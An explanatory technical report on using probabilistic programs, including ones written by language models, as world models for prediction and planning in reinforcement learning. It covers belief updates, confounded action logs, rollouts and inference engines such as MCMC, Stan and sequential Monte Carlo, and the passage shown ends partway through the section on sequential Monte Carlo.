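# Probabilistic programs as learned world models for prediction and planning

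## World models, probabilistic programs and why they are combined

A world model predicts how an environment will respond to an agent's actions. The agent, such as a robot, a game-playing program or a system that runs a shop's inventory, uses these predictions to choose its actions. A probabilistic program is code that makes random choices, so it defines a probability distribution over its outputs, whereas ordinary code would give a single answer. Such a program can serve as a world model if it takes the current state of the environment and an action and generates the next state, making random choices wherever the outcome is uncertain. People wrote these models by hand for a long time, and since about 2023 large language models have also been writing them.

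"World model" has several meanings. The company World Labs, in *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), sorts world models by their output. Renderers produce pixels for people to look at, simulators produce states that a program can compute with, and planners produce actions. A video generator that draws attractive but physically impossible flames is a renderer, and it is little help to an agent that needs to know whether the fire will spread. The survey *World Models* (2026) includes systems in which a language model describes the next state in plain text. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), found no consensus on the term and proposed reserving it for compressed models of the physical world.

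This report uses "world model" as it is used in model-based reinforcement learning, where an agent learns how its environment behaves and then uses that knowledge to plan. A world model predicts the next state from the current state and an action. It doesn't have to generate images, and the "world" doesn't have to be physical. It can be the rules of an Atari game, for example.

### States, actions and beliefs

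The standard picture is a loop. The agent is in some state s and takes an action a; the environment moves to a next state s′ and pays the agent a reward, which is just a number saying how good that step was. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, give the usual formal version, the Markov decision process or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function R(s, a) and a transition function. The transition function is the part that a world model tries to reproduce:

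P(s′ | s, a) = the probability that the next state is s′, given that the agent takes action a in state s.

For any fixed s and a, these probabilities sum to 1. In a deterministic environment, one next state has probability 1 and all the others have probability 0. "Markov" means that the distribution of the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. Whether this holds depends partly on what the state includes. A ball's position and velocity together may determine where it goes next, but its position alone does not.

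The agent wants as much reward as it can get over the long run. The usual convention is to discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, which keeps the total finite. An action is then worth

R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

where the sum runs over all possible next states and V(s′) is the discounted reward the agent can expect from s′ onward. An agent that has P and R can work this out in its head, so to speak, before it does anything. An agent without them has to find out by trying.

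In an MDP, the agent always knows what state it is in, but real agents usually don't. In an example from Kaelbling and colleagues, a corridor in an office building sometimes looks like a corner to a robot. A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, adds a set of observations and a function P(o | s′, a), the probability of observing o after action a has led to state s′. Because the state is hidden, the agent keeps a belief b, a probability distribution over the states it might be in.

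The agent tracks a belief rather than only the most probable state because it should behave differently when it is lost than when it is sure of its position. If lost, it might stop to read a sign, for example. The belief represents how uncertain the agent is, and Kaelbling and colleagues note that a correctly computed belief contains all the information from the agent's past that is relevant to the present state.

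Updating a belief is an application of Bayes' rule, the formula for revising the probability of a hypothesis X after seeing evidence Y:

P(X | Y) = P(Y | X) P(X) / P(Y).

P(X) is the prior, the probability before the evidence came in. P(Y | X) is the likelihood, the probability that the hypothesis gives to the evidence that in fact turned up, and P(X | Y) is the posterior. For a POMDP the rule becomes

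b′(s′) = P(o | s′, a) Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o | a, b),

with the sum over all the states s that the agent might have been in. The sum pushes the old belief through the transition function, the factor in front of it favours states that explain the new observation well, and the denominator makes the result add up to 1.

Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of an agent in a corridor of four squares, with the goal on the third. The other three squares look alike. When the agent tries to step east, it moves east with probability 0.9 and west otherwise, but stays where it is if a wall blocks the move. If the agent initially assigns probability 1/3 to each of the three squares without the goal, then steps east and does not see the goal, it should assign 0.1 to the first square and 0.45 to each of the second and fourth. Had it started on the second square, it would very probably have reached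 the goal. If it steps east again and still does not see the goal, the probability of the fourth square rises to about 0.74. The transition function lets the agent learn a good deal about where it is from not seeing the goal.

### Sampling, scoring and conditioning

A probabilistic program can describe distributions like these when a table would be too large or too tedious to write. *Probabilistic Programming* (Gordon, Henzinger and colleagues, 2014) defines it as an ordinary program that can also draw values at random and condition variables on observations. The paper adds that people write ordinary programs to run them, whereas the purpose of a probabilistic program is to specify a distribution.

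Suppose a door is locked with probability 0.3. A locked door never opens when pushed, and an unlocked one opens 90% of the time because it sometimes sticks.

```
def push_door():
    locked = sample(Bernoulli(0.3))
    opens  = sample(Bernoulli(0.0 if locked else 0.9))
    return locked, opens
```

Bernoulli(p) is like a weighted coin flip that comes up true with probability p. Each run of the program draws one sample. One run might return an unlocked door that opens, and the next might return a locked door that stays shut.

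Scoring an outcome means computing its probability. The probability that the door is unlocked but sticks is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, and the probability that it is locked and stays shut is 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. A push can fail only in these two ways, so the program gives a failed push a probability of 0.37.

Now suppose an agent that cannot see the lock pushes the door, and the door stays shut. Conditioning on this observation means keeping only the runs in which the door stays shut and rescaling their probabilities to sum to 1. Out of 1,000 runs, the door would open in about 630, so we discard those. The door is locked in 300 of the remaining 370. The probability that the door is locked therefore rises from 0.3 to 0.3/0.37, or about 0.81, which is also what Bayes' rule gives.

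With the new figure, the predicted chance of getting through falls from 0.63 for the first push to 0.17 for a second, assuming that an unlocked door sticks or gives way independently on each push. Looking for a key may therefore now be the better plan.

Nearly every programming language has a random-number generator, but a probabilistic programming language also supports conditioning. In *An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming*, van de Meent, Paige and colleagues (2018) classify languages without constructs for conditioning, and the machinery to carry it out, as stochastic simulation languages. They also treat a distribution as, in effect, an object with two methods, one that draws samples and one that returns the probability (or density) of a value. An agent could imagine futures using only the first method, but it needs the second to learn from what it observes.

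Conditioning is also the more computationally demanding half. The denominator in Bayes' rule is a sum or an integral over every combination of hidden choices that the program could have made. It has only two terms in the door example, but van de Meent and colleagues call it intractable in general. Most inference (computing the conditioned distribution) is therefore approximate and usually consists of many sampled runs.

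Learning uses the same operation. If the agent isn't given the door's 10% chance of sticking, the program can draw that rate at random too, and the agent can infer it by conditioning on a record of past pushes. The program's rules can also be treated as unknown and inferred in the same way.

The transition program for a whole environment works like the door example on a larger scale. *One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes its world model as a probabilistic program that "generates the next state's observables" from the current state and action. An observable is one measurable feature of the state, such as a zombie's position or the number of logs in an inventory. P(s′ | s, a) is the distribution of the program's output given the current state s and action a.

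### Where the combination came from

World Labs and the Shanghai team trace the idea of a world model to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that minds reason by running small models of reality to anticipate events. Richard Sutton's 1990 Dyna architecture brought the idea into reinforcement learning by joining real experience, model learning, planning and action in one loop, though neither Craik's proposal nor Dyna required the model to be a program.

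Languages for probabilistic models existed by the 1990s, but the use of programs as world models grew mainly out of Church, a dialect of Lisp introduced by Goodman, Mansinghka and colleagues (2008). Evaluating an expression in Church draws a sample, and a procedure named "query" draws a sample subject to a condition. At the time, researchers mostly wrote the inference algorithm for each new model by hand. Church supplied general-purpose algorithms that worked on any program in the language, but Goodman and colleagues conceded that their implementation was not yet efficient enough for typical machine-learning applications.

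Two ideas in that paper anticipate most of the later work. One of its example programs chooses an agent's move in a small traffic-light game by conditioning on reward. This approach is called planning as inference, and Levine (2018) later reviewed it at length in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*. Goodman and colleagues also pointed out that a query could range over programs, with a second program as the prior, and so could be used to learn programs from data.

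*Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) describes EMPA, an agent that learns video games by representing each one as a short program. The program specifies what kinds of object there are, what happens when two of them touch, and how to win. EMPA used Bayes' rule to score candidate programs against what it had seen, then planned using the most probable one. With only ten kinds of object, there are more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible games. EMPA's learning efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 of 90 games, while DDQN, a standard deep-learning agent of the time, was more than a hundred times less efficient than people on 67 of them.

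The gap is striking, but EMPA started with built-in knowledge. It received the game as a list of objects and contacts, and it searched for models in a subset of a language designed for writing such games. Tsividis and colleagues say they do not regard DDQN as a baseline, and they present the gap as a measure of the value of built-in knowledge. EMPA does not show where that knowledge would come from when nobody has already designed a suitable language.

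In *From Word Models to World Models*, Wong, Grand and colleagues (2023) used a language model to translate English sentences into statements in a probabilistic programming language, then reasoned by running inference on the resulting program. Their examples are small, such as who will win a tug-of-war or who is related to whom, and they present the work as a proposal. From 2025 on, researchers gave language models recorded experience to work from. In *LLM-Guided Probabilistic Program Induction for POMDP Model Estimation*, Curtis, Tang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write each part of a POMDP as a short probabilistic program, starting from ten demonstrations. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, and Khan and colleagues built models of whole games from many small programs.

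### What the combination is supposed to buy

The main alternative to a program is a neural world model, a network that learns to predict what comes next by adjusting millions of numerical weights. Advocates' first argument for programs is that they need less data. A rule such as "if the player touches a skull, the player dies" covers every skull on every level once written, and a language model can suggest it after one example because its training text includes enough about games. Piriyakulkij and colleagues contrast this with Diamond, a neural model that would still predict the player walking through a wall after almost 100 hours of training observations.

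The claim is plausible, but the two kinds of system often solve different problems. Neural world models commonly start from images, while PoE-World starts from a list of objects that a detector has already extracted from the image. Piriyakulkij and colleagues had to modify the detector by hand for each game, so some of the saving in data comes from work that people did before the learning began.

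Another claimed advantage of probabilistic programs is explicit uncertainty, though this is easy to overstate because neural models can also output probabilities. The difference is that a program names each random choice. One can query the door program about the lock because "locked" is a variable in it, whereas the hidden quantities inside a trained network generally have no labels.

Another reason to write world models as programs is that people can read them. Khan and colleagues want models that people can interpret, edit and verify, and a program as small as the door example clearly allows this. PoE-World's programs, however, can run to more than 4,000 lines. A person can still read any one rule, but it's much less clear that they can predict what all the rules will do together.

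The other alternative is plain deterministic code, which is also readable and presumably needs almost as little data. Probabilistic programs have the advantage when there is chance or hidden state. If a zombie wanders at random, deterministic code can predict only one next position and gives every other position probability zero. Taken strictly, the first time the zombie goes elsewhere, that one observation refutes the entire program, including the parts that were right. For hidden state, deterministic code can list the possibilities (locked, unlocked) but can't represent that one of them now has a probability of 0.81.

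A world model does not need probabilities when the environment is deterministic and the code matches it exactly. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026), a planner searched three steps ahead through an exact, deterministic program for a simulated software project. It scored 7.5, the same as a planner that searched through the true environment. A simple reactive rule with no model scored 5.0. A planner that used a language model to predict each next state scored 0.0, worse than acting at random, although it could search only two steps ahead.

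Many environments have some features that follow fixed rules and others that vary by chance, and a world model can handle the two separately. In *CASSANDRA*, Lymperopoulos, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2026) have a language model write ordinary code for the rule-based features. For the features that vary by chance, the language model helps work out which influence which, and a probabilistic model of those dependencies predicts their values. They tested this on simulations of a coffee shop and a theme park, and report significant gains over their baselines in both prediction and planning.

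## Writing a program that predicts the next state

The first step in writing a transition program is to decide what a state contains. A state is a record with named fields, and the program can read and change only those fields. In the Tiger problem, a standard small POMDP, an agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a treasure behind the other. The agent can open a door or listen, and listening identifies the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. The state needs only one field, the tiger's location, which is either left or right.

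Larger environments need many more fields, and some are easy to miss. In Crafter-OO, a survival game rebuilt by Khan and colleagues, a state has more than 100 entries, covering the player, the creatures, the terrain and the daylight. One entry is a counter called "recover". A law that the language model wrote for this game adds a point of health once the counter has reached a threshold, provided the player is awake. If the state left out the counter, health would appear to rise at random, and a modeller might write a random event in place of the timer. *Tycho* (2026) describes a system that writes Python models of puzzle games. These programs also carry forward information that the current picture doesn't show, such as a counter, a camera offset or the selected tool.

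It also matters which fields the program updates directly and which it computes from the others. *VisualPatchWorld* (2026) describes a two-link arm whose state holds both the joint angles and the fingertip position. The fingertip position follows from the angles, so a correct program updates the angles first and then computes the position from them. Every baseline code world model in the paper, across three language models, moved the fingertip directly, as if it were a free-floating point. Fitting the programs' constants to data could not fix this error, because their mechanism did not include the joints.

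The modeller also chooses which observables to use when comparing a prediction with what happened. Khan and colleagues use one function to flatten the nested game state into a list of simple values, such as the player's x-coordinate, and a second function to rebuild a full state from predicted values. The comparison leaves out any feature that isn't on the list. Curtis and colleagues say one limitation of their own method is that people still have to design the representation.

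### The four components

Curtis and colleagues split a POMDP into four short programs, which define the initial state, the transition, the observation and the reward. They write the programs in Pyro, a probabilistic programming library for Python. The version of Tiger below uses the simpler notation of the door example. Its rewards come from Kaelbling and colleagues' 1998 paper: −1 for listening, +10 for the treasure and −100 for the tiger.

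```
def initial_state():
    return "left" if sample(Bernoulli(0.5)) else "right"

def transition(tiger, action):
    if action == "listen":
        return tiger                 # listening changes nothing
    return initial_state()           # opening a door starts a new round

def observation(next_tiger, action):
    if action != "listen":
        return "nothing"
    correct = sample(Bernoulli(0.85))
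    return next_tiger if correct else opposite(next_tiger)

def reward(tiger, action, next_tiger):
    if action == "listen":
        return -1
    return -100 if action == "open_" + tiger else 10
```

In each time step, the program calls the transition function on the current state, then the observation function on the new state, then the reward function on both states. The reward function has to use the tiger's old location because opening a door puts the tiger behind a random door for the next round. If it used `next_tiger` instead, the reward for opening a door would be random, whatever the agent had heard. If the game ended when a door opened, the program would also need to signal the end. In Curtis and colleagues' template for grid-world games, the reward function returns that signal along with the reward.

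A random draw in `initial_state` happens once and its result persists, while a draw in `transition` or `observation` happens again at every step. The door program in the previous section drew `locked` inside the push function, which works for a single push. But if a simulated robot keeps calling the function, each call draws a new value of `locked`, and the robot gets through within five pushes 99% of the time. Drawing `locked` in the initial state instead lowers this to 70%, because pushing never opens a locked door. In Tiger, `correct` is drawn again for each listening action, so errors are independent and repeated listening gives the agent more information. If the agent had a permanent hearing fault, `correct` would belong in the initial state, and listening a second time would add no information.

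Transition programs for larger environments need more internal structure. Lymperopoulos and colleagues divide the rule-based part of their program into three kinds of function. Precondition functions check whether an action is possible, action functions apply its direct effects, and a "dynamic" function applies changes that happen regardless of the action, such as paying salaries at the end of the day. The functions return changes to the state because earlier work found that language models predict changes more reliably than whole next states.

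### Three ways to put in randomness

A world model may need randomness even when the environment has none. The state of Crafter-OO includes the internal state of its random-number generator, so the same state and action always lead to the same next state, and a deterministic model is possible in theory. But each creature's move uses the generator's next number, so an exact model would have to update the zombies in the same order as the simulator does. Khan and colleagues compare this to tracking every molecule in a gas. They prefer to learn laws such as "zombies wander, but chase the player when near" and treat the remaining variation as random.

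The most direct way to do this is to write explicit random draws, as in the Tiger program. Explicit draws give each random choice a name and let several outcomes depend on a common cause. One of Khan and colleagues' laws for skeletons lists three equally likely next x-coordinates (stay, plus one, minus one) and, separately, three next y-coordinates. Drawn independently, these give nine possible positions, four of them diagonal. If skeletons move along only one axis at a time, the law assigns 4/9 of its probability to moves that never happen. A program could avoid this by first drawing a direction and then setting both coordinates from it. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) makes the general point that DeepProbLog, a language that combines logic rules with neural networks, can express dependent concepts through shared causes even though its basic random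 choices are independent.

The difficulty is getting the probabilities right. Curtis and colleagues scored a program by its coverage, the share of recorded outcomes to which it gave a nonzero probability. They had tried measures of distance between distributions, but found them more prone to overfitting and harder for a language model to interpret. A Tiger program with a listening accuracy of 60% gets the same coverage score as one with 85%. The paper reports that the learned distributions were sometimes too broad.

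Piriyakulkij and colleagues instead add noise around deterministic code. Each of their small programs sets an object's attributes to definite values. The system then turns each value into a distribution with a single peak at that value and some probability on every other value, and gives a uniform distribution to any attribute the program did not set. They found this much more effective than asking language models for probabilistic programs, presumably because ordinary Python is far more common in the training data. Because of the noise, one surprising observation no longer refutes a whole program.

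However, this kind of noise does not represent any particular event in the environment. It fits the Tiger's observation exactly, because code that always returns the true side, with a 15% chance of the other side added, gives the same distribution as before. The same noise around the transition would sometimes make the tiger change places while the agent listened. Noise around a single prediction is also a poor description of an animal that goes either left or right but never straight on, although a combination of several programs whose predictions peak in different places can describe this. Because the noise allows many impossible futures, Piriyakulkij and colleagues also learn hard constraints that rule some of them out.

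Some distributions are too irregular for anyone to write down, such as the number of customers who will visit a coffee shop tomorrow. For these, code can call a conditional distribution learned from data. Lymperopoulos and colleagues first run the rule-based code, then sample the remaining variables in order from small neural networks, each of which receives the variables it depends on:

P(next state) = P(rule-based part | past) × Π P(variable | its causes today, rule-based part, past).

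The networks learn to output a distribution of possible values, because a planner needs to sample outcomes, including bad days that an average would hide. However, training the coffee-shop model took 90 recorded runs of 50 days each, nobody can read the rule inside a fitted network, and someone has to specify in advance which variables are rule-based and which are random.

The experiments also show how much the dependencies between random variables matter. A version that predicted each variable independently had about the same average prediction error as the full model, but when a planner used the two models to run the shop, the independent version finished with an average budget of 4,853 and the full model with 9,951. The independent version did not capture that satisfied customers bring in more customers on the same day, and it sometimes went bankrupt. The planner had the true simulator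 for the rule-based effects in this test, so the difference came from the random part alone. A version with the wrong dependencies, which chained the variables in a random order, did even worse, finishing with 988. In the harder theme-park simulation, however, the randomly chained version did better than the independent one, with 47% of parks surviving against 29%, and the full model reached 95%. It is therefore unclear which default is safest when the dependencies are unknown, but average error is evidently a poor test of whether a model has them right.

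### Hidden state or full history

The Tiger program has a latent state, a hidden variable that the program carries forward. Piriyakulkij and colleagues do without one. Their programs take everything the agent has seen and done so far and predict the next observation:

P(oₜ₊₁ | o₁, …, oₜ, a₁, …, aₜ).

The two formulations are mathematically equivalent. For Tiger, a history program would count the sounds from each side since the last door opened and predict the next sound from those counts, without representing the tiger.

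They prefer history because it is more modular. Suppose a learner discovers that it matters how long a player has been falling. With a latent state, "time spent falling" becomes part of the state that every program must take as input and produce as output, so even the program that determines whether the player is dead has to be updated. With history, one program can count the falling frames, and the others don't need to change.

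This argument is strongest when the learner has to discover the latent variables. In ordinary code, adding a field to a record does not break functions that never read it, and Khan and colleagues' laws work the same way because each sets only the few fields it governs. But if the new field's value is hidden, the learner has to infer it. The best guess depends on what all the other programs predict, so changing one program can alter how well the rest fit.

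Using the history also takes more computation as the episode gets longer. A program that rereads the whole record at every step reads about 50 million frames in a 10,000-frame game. A planner has to keep a separate history for each future it simulates, and it can't easily merge futures that reach the same situation. For example, stepping left and then right leaves a player in the same place as stepping right and then left, but the two histories differ. With a Markov state, the planner could detect that the two situations are the same and plan from there only once.

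*Tycho*'s programs update counters and similar fields from the sequence of actions. This gives a compact state when the past fully determines the hidden quantity, such as time spent falling. It doesn't work for the tiger problem, where past sounds can't establish the tiger's location with certainty, so the agent needs a belief over its possible locations.

### Why the action is an input

All of these programs take the action as a function argument and contain no probability distribution over actions, because whoever chose the actions in the logs may have had information the robot lacks. In the door example, 30% of doors are locked, and an unlocked door opens on 90% of pushes. A human operator who can see the locks pushes only unlocked doors, so 90% of the pushes in the logs succeed. A robot that can't see the locks and pushes any door it meets will succeed 0.7 × 0.9 = 63% of the time. If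 it had learned P(opens | push) from the logs, it would predict 90%.

The logs record what happened when the operator chose to push. The robot needs to know what would happen if something set the action to "push" regardless of the lock, which the literature on causality writes as P(opens | do(push)). Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, lists three conditions under which the two agree. In terms of the doors, they are:

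- Consistency: where the operator pushed, the recorded outcome is the one that setting the action to "push" would have produced.
- Conditional exchangeability: given what the logs record, the operator's choice carries no further information about how the door would respond.
- Positivity: in every recorded situation that the robot will ask about, the operator sometimes took the action in question.

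The operator's logs fail on exchangeability because the choice to push a door reveals that it is unlocked. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) explains why such gaps are common: recording every factor that influenced a decision can be expensive or impossible. Recording whether each door was locked would restore exchangeability, but positivity would then fail because the operator never pushed a locked door. Yu proves that when either condition fails, two environments can produce identical logs yet respond differently to the same action. More logs from the same operator would not help distinguish them. The modeller could instead have someone deliberately push a few locked doors, or write into the program that locked doors stay shut, if that is already known.

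Without either, the logs still limit what the robot's success rate could be. Suppose they show that the operator walked past 30% of the doors. The pushed doors contribute 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 to the robot's success rate, and the skipped doors could contribute anything from 0 to 0.3, so the true rate lies between 63% and 93%. *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this reasoning to many steps. Its method plans with the worst transition function compatible with the logs, which gives a lower bound on the chance of reaching a goal. In the door example, the lower bound of 63% is also the true rate, but such bounds can be very pessimistic.

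A related mistake can occur even when the model is correct. Suppose someone models the operator and the door together:

```
def logged_push():
    locked = sample(Bernoulli(0.3))
    push   = not locked              # the operator's habit
    opens  = push and sample(Bernoulli(0.9))
    return push, opens
```

This program describes the logs perfectly, but if the robot decides to push and then conditions the program on `push` being true, it will infer from its own decision that the door is unlocked. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) calls this a self-delusion. In its example, one of two boxes holds a prize, and a model learns from an expert who always knows which. An agent that imitates the expert without knowing where the prize is picks a box at random, conditions on its pick and becomes certain that the box holds the prize, although the correct probability is still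 one half. The remedy is to let the agent learn from the effects of its actions but never from the fact that it chose them.

Writing `transition(state, action)` builds in this remedy, because the function has no model of how anyone chooses actions and so can't infer anything from the choice. Ortega and colleagues note that control engineers have always worked this way, using the action to select a distribution. The function's form doesn't correct for bad data, though. Someone who fits the probability of opening to the operator's logs, which omit the locks, will still put 0.9 into a well-formed transition program.

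### Predicting by rollout

With the four components in place, an agent can predict several steps ahead by running them in a loop.

```
def rollout(policy, steps):
    state, seen, total = initial_state(), [], 0
    for _ in range(steps):
        action     = policy(seen)
        next_state = transition(state, action)
        seen.append(observation(next_state, action))
        total     += reward(state, action, next_state)
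        state      = next_state
    return total
```

The policy, the rule that picks actions, receives only what the agent would have seen. Passing it `state` would simulate an agent that can see through doors, which would make every plan look better than it is.

A single rollout gives one possible future. To estimate a probability, one runs many and counts. If 1,000 simulated robots each push a door once, about 630 doors will open, but the exact number varies from one batch to the next. The standard error of the estimated proportion is

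√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.63 × 0.37/1,000) ≈ 0.015,

or about 1.5 percentage points, so roughly 95% of batches will give an estimate between 60% and 66%. Halving the error takes four times as many rollouts.

The main advantage of sampling is that a larger state or a longer horizon does not in itself increase the error. For a given number of rollouts, the error depends only on how much the outcome varies. With three possible outcomes per step, there are about 2 × 10¹⁴ possible futures over 30 steps, too many to list, but 1,000 samples still estimate the chance of success to within one or two percentage points. Sampling is less reliable for rare events. An accident with a probability of one in a thousand will be missing from 37% of batches of 1,000 rollouts, and a planner using one of those batches would assign the accident zero probability.

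More rollouts reduce only the sampling error. In one of Khan and colleagues' tests, a player with low health must defeat two zombies, either immediately or after making a sword. In the real game, the plan with the sword scored 2.0 damage per second and the plan without it scored 1.0. Rollouts in the learned model gave 2.03 and 1.67, which ranks the plans correctly but overestimates the worse one by two thirds. Each plan was run ten times, so some of the gap may be due to chance, but any part caused by a wrong law would remain however many rollouts were run.

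### Uncertainty about the program itself

The rollouts described so far cover the chance events inside one program. The agent may also be unsure which program is right, or what its parameters are. Chance within the model is called aleatoric uncertainty. Ignorance about the model is called epistemic uncertainty, and only this kind shrinks as the agent learns more.

To carry both through a rollout, the agent draws a program and its parameters once at the start, in proportion to their probability, and keeps them fixed until the end. It still draws chance events afresh at each step, as before. Suppose the agent gives equal probability to two programs, one in which an unlocked door opens on 90% of pushes and one in which it opens on 50%. The probability that a single push opens a door is 70%, whether the agent keeps the program fixed or redraws it at every step. But the probability that three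 unlocked doors all stay shut after one push each is (0.1³ + 0.5³)/2 = 6.3% with a fixed program and only 0.3³ = 2.7% with redrawing. Redrawing gives a lower figure because it ignores that the first failure is evidence that doors stick often, which makes further failures more likely.

Reporting the results for each program separately also helps. In this example, the combined estimate of 70% has a standard error of only 1.5 points, even though no possible version of the world has a success rate near 70%. From separate figures of 90% and 50%, the agent can learn that it may be worth trying a few doors before committing to a plan. Neural world models often use the same idea. As the survey *World Models* explains, people train several networks on the same data and treat disagreement among them as a sign that the agent is in an unfamiliar state. Plan2Explore, one of the systems it covers, rewards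 an agent for seeking out such states.

Methods that learn programs usually keep only the best candidate. *VisualPatchWorld* prompts a language model for a set of qualitatively different programs, fits each program's constants to the same data, and selects the one with the lowest error on held-out multi-step rollouts. This is a sensible way to choose, but planning then ignores the other programs and any information they might have given about the agent's uncertainty. Keeping them all would be better, though it would not have been enough for the two-link arm. All the baseline programs moved the fingertip as a free point, so they could have agreed closely with one another and still been wrong about how the arm moves.

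## Choosing a language and an inference engine

The language largely determines which inference engines are available. An inference engine is the software that carries out conditioning. Each engine works well on some programs and badly, or not at all, on others.

### What a world model asks of a language

A robot's world model mixes discrete variables, such as whether a door is locked, with continuous ones, such as the robot's position. Its code may also branch and loop depending on random outcomes. For example, simulating a robot that pushes a door until it opens may take one random draw or twenty. The number of objects can change too, so a fixed list of variables can't describe the model. Belle (2018), in *Probabilistic Planning by Probabilistic Programming*, gives a rule for object tracking in which removing one object reveals others behind it, typically one but possibly none or several.

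Observations arrive one at a time, and the agent has to update its belief before it acts again. A planner may then need thousands of rollouts per decision, preferably run in parallel on a graphics processor (GPU). If the program contains unknown numbers, such as a friction coefficient, gradients help to fit them by showing which way to change each number and how much difference the change would make.

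These requirements conflict. Gradients require a score that varies smoothly, which rules out a lock that is either on or off. GPUs are fastest when every rollout performs the same operations, which loops of random length prevent. NumPyro, a Python library built on the numerical package JAX, is very fast partly because JAX compiles the whole model. But according to NumPyro's PyPI page, users may have to rewrite models in a more functional style, without side effects that JAX cannot trace.

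### Exact engines

The simplest engine uses enumeration, which lists every combination of hidden choices, scores each one and adds up the scores. The answer is exact, but 20 binary hidden variables have about a million combinations and 40 have about 10¹². At a million combinations per second, enumeration takes about a second for 20 variables and almost 13 days for 40.

A model's structure can make the sum much smaller. A binary variable that can change over 40 time steps has about 10¹² possible histories, but updating the belief one step at a time involves only four transitions per step, or 160 in all. This helps less when one observation depends on many hidden variables, because the engine may then have to sum over combinations of their values. Enumeration also can't list every value of a continuous variable, or every run of a loop with no upper limit, unless the modeller rounds the values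 or cuts the loop short.

ProbLog, a probabilistic language based on the logic language Prolog, often avoids full enumeration by compiling questions into circuits. Its programs consist of logical rules and facts with probabilities, such as Belle's example `0.6 :: onTable(c)`. ProbLog turns a question into a logical formula over the facts, then compiles the formula into a circuit of additions and multiplications.

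Suppose a robot can reach a room through door A, or through doors B and C in succession, and each door opens independently with probability 0.63. Adding the probabilities of the two routes gives 0.63 + 0.63² ≈ 1.03, which is impossible. The sum counts the cases in which both routes are open twice. A compiled circuit can split on door A first and consider the other route only when A stays shut:

0.63 + 0.37 × 0.63² ≈ 0.78.

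The engine can reuse the circuit if the probabilities change, which is convenient for fitting. But the circuit can grow exponentially when many rules share the same facts, and every extra time step adds more facts. The basic language also has no continuous variables.

### Markov chain Monte Carlo

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) replaces the full list with a random walk through the possible hidden values. In its simplest form, the engine proposes a change and accepts it if the new values have a higher score. Otherwise, it accepts the change with a probability equal to the new score divided by the old one.

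In the first section's example of the door that stayed shut, the scores were 0.3 for "locked" and 0.07 for "unlocked but stuck". From "locked", the walk moves to "unlocked but stuck" with probability 0.07/0.3 ≈ 0.23, and from there it always moves back. It therefore spends 81% of its steps at "locked", which agrees with Bayes' rule. The denominator in Bayes' rule cancels in the ratio of scores, so it never has to be computed.

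The walk fails when it can't reach every plausible region in a reasonable time. If a robot could be in either of two similar corridors, and its sensors rule out all the positions in between, a walk that changes the position slightly at each step may stay in one corridor for the entire run.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) uses gradients to make longer moves. It simulates a ball rolling over a landscape in which probable values lie on low ground. The No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS) is a version of HMC that sets the length of each roll automatically. These methods work well with many continuous variables, but their performance depends on the shape of the landscape, and therefore on how the program is written.

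NumPyro's documentation shows this with a model of coaching effects in eight schools, where one unknown, tau, is the spread of the effects between schools. When the program drew each school's effect directly from a distribution with spread tau, 1,000 draws of tau were equivalent to only about 91 independent ones, and the simulated motion broke down 19 times. A second program, which defines the same distribution, drew from a standard normal distribution and then rescaled the result. Its 1,000 draws of tau were equivalent to 489 independent ones, and the simulated motion never broke down.

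HMC doesn't solve the two-corridor problem either. *Calibration, Not Compilation* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studied errors in NumPyro programs. Its main results exclude mixture models, in which each data point comes from one of several hidden groups, because NUTS failed to converge on them even when the program was correct. A modeller who sees this failure can't immediately tell whether the world model or the engine is at fault.

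### Why Stan needs discrete hidden variables summed out

Stan, which statisticians use widely, relies mainly on NUTS. A Stan program defines a score for given values of the hidden variables, although it looks like a list of random draws. Stan's developers renamed its "sampling statements" to "distribution statements" because some users wrongly assumed that these lines drew samples.

HMC needs the slope of this score in every hidden direction. A lock has no values between locked and unlocked, so there is no slope to follow. The modeller has to remove the lock by adding up the two cases. If r is the unknown probability that an unlocked door sticks, then

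P(shut | r) = 0.3 + 0.7r.

This varies smoothly with r, so NUTS can estimate r from a record of pushes. The probability that the lock is engaged after a failed push can still be calculated as 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7r), which is 0.81 when r = 0.1.

Doing the sum by hand is error-prone. If the same door stays shut on two pushes, the correct formula is 0.3 + 0.7r², which is about 0.31 when r = 0.1. Squaring the one-push formula gives about 0.14, because it wrongly treats the lock as redrawn between pushes. The restriction applies only to hidden variables, so the recorded data can be discrete.

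NumPyro can do these sums automatically when each discrete variable has finitely many values and the sums are small enough to compute. It also offers samplers such as MixedHMC, which handle discrete and continuous variables together. Automatic summation prevents algebra mistakes, but the computation still grows exponentially when many hidden variables depend on one another.

### Sequential Monte Carlo and variational inference

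Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) runs many copies of the program in parallel. After each observation, it weights every copy by how well that copy predicted the observation, then duplicates copies with high weights and drops those with low weights. A particle filter is SMC applied to a changing hidden state, and Curtis and colleagues use one in all their domains.

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) suits world models well. It only has to run the program forward and score observations, so the program can branch, loop and create objects freely. Each simulated copy of the world can contain a different number of objects, and the engine can take in a new observation without reprocessing the old ones.

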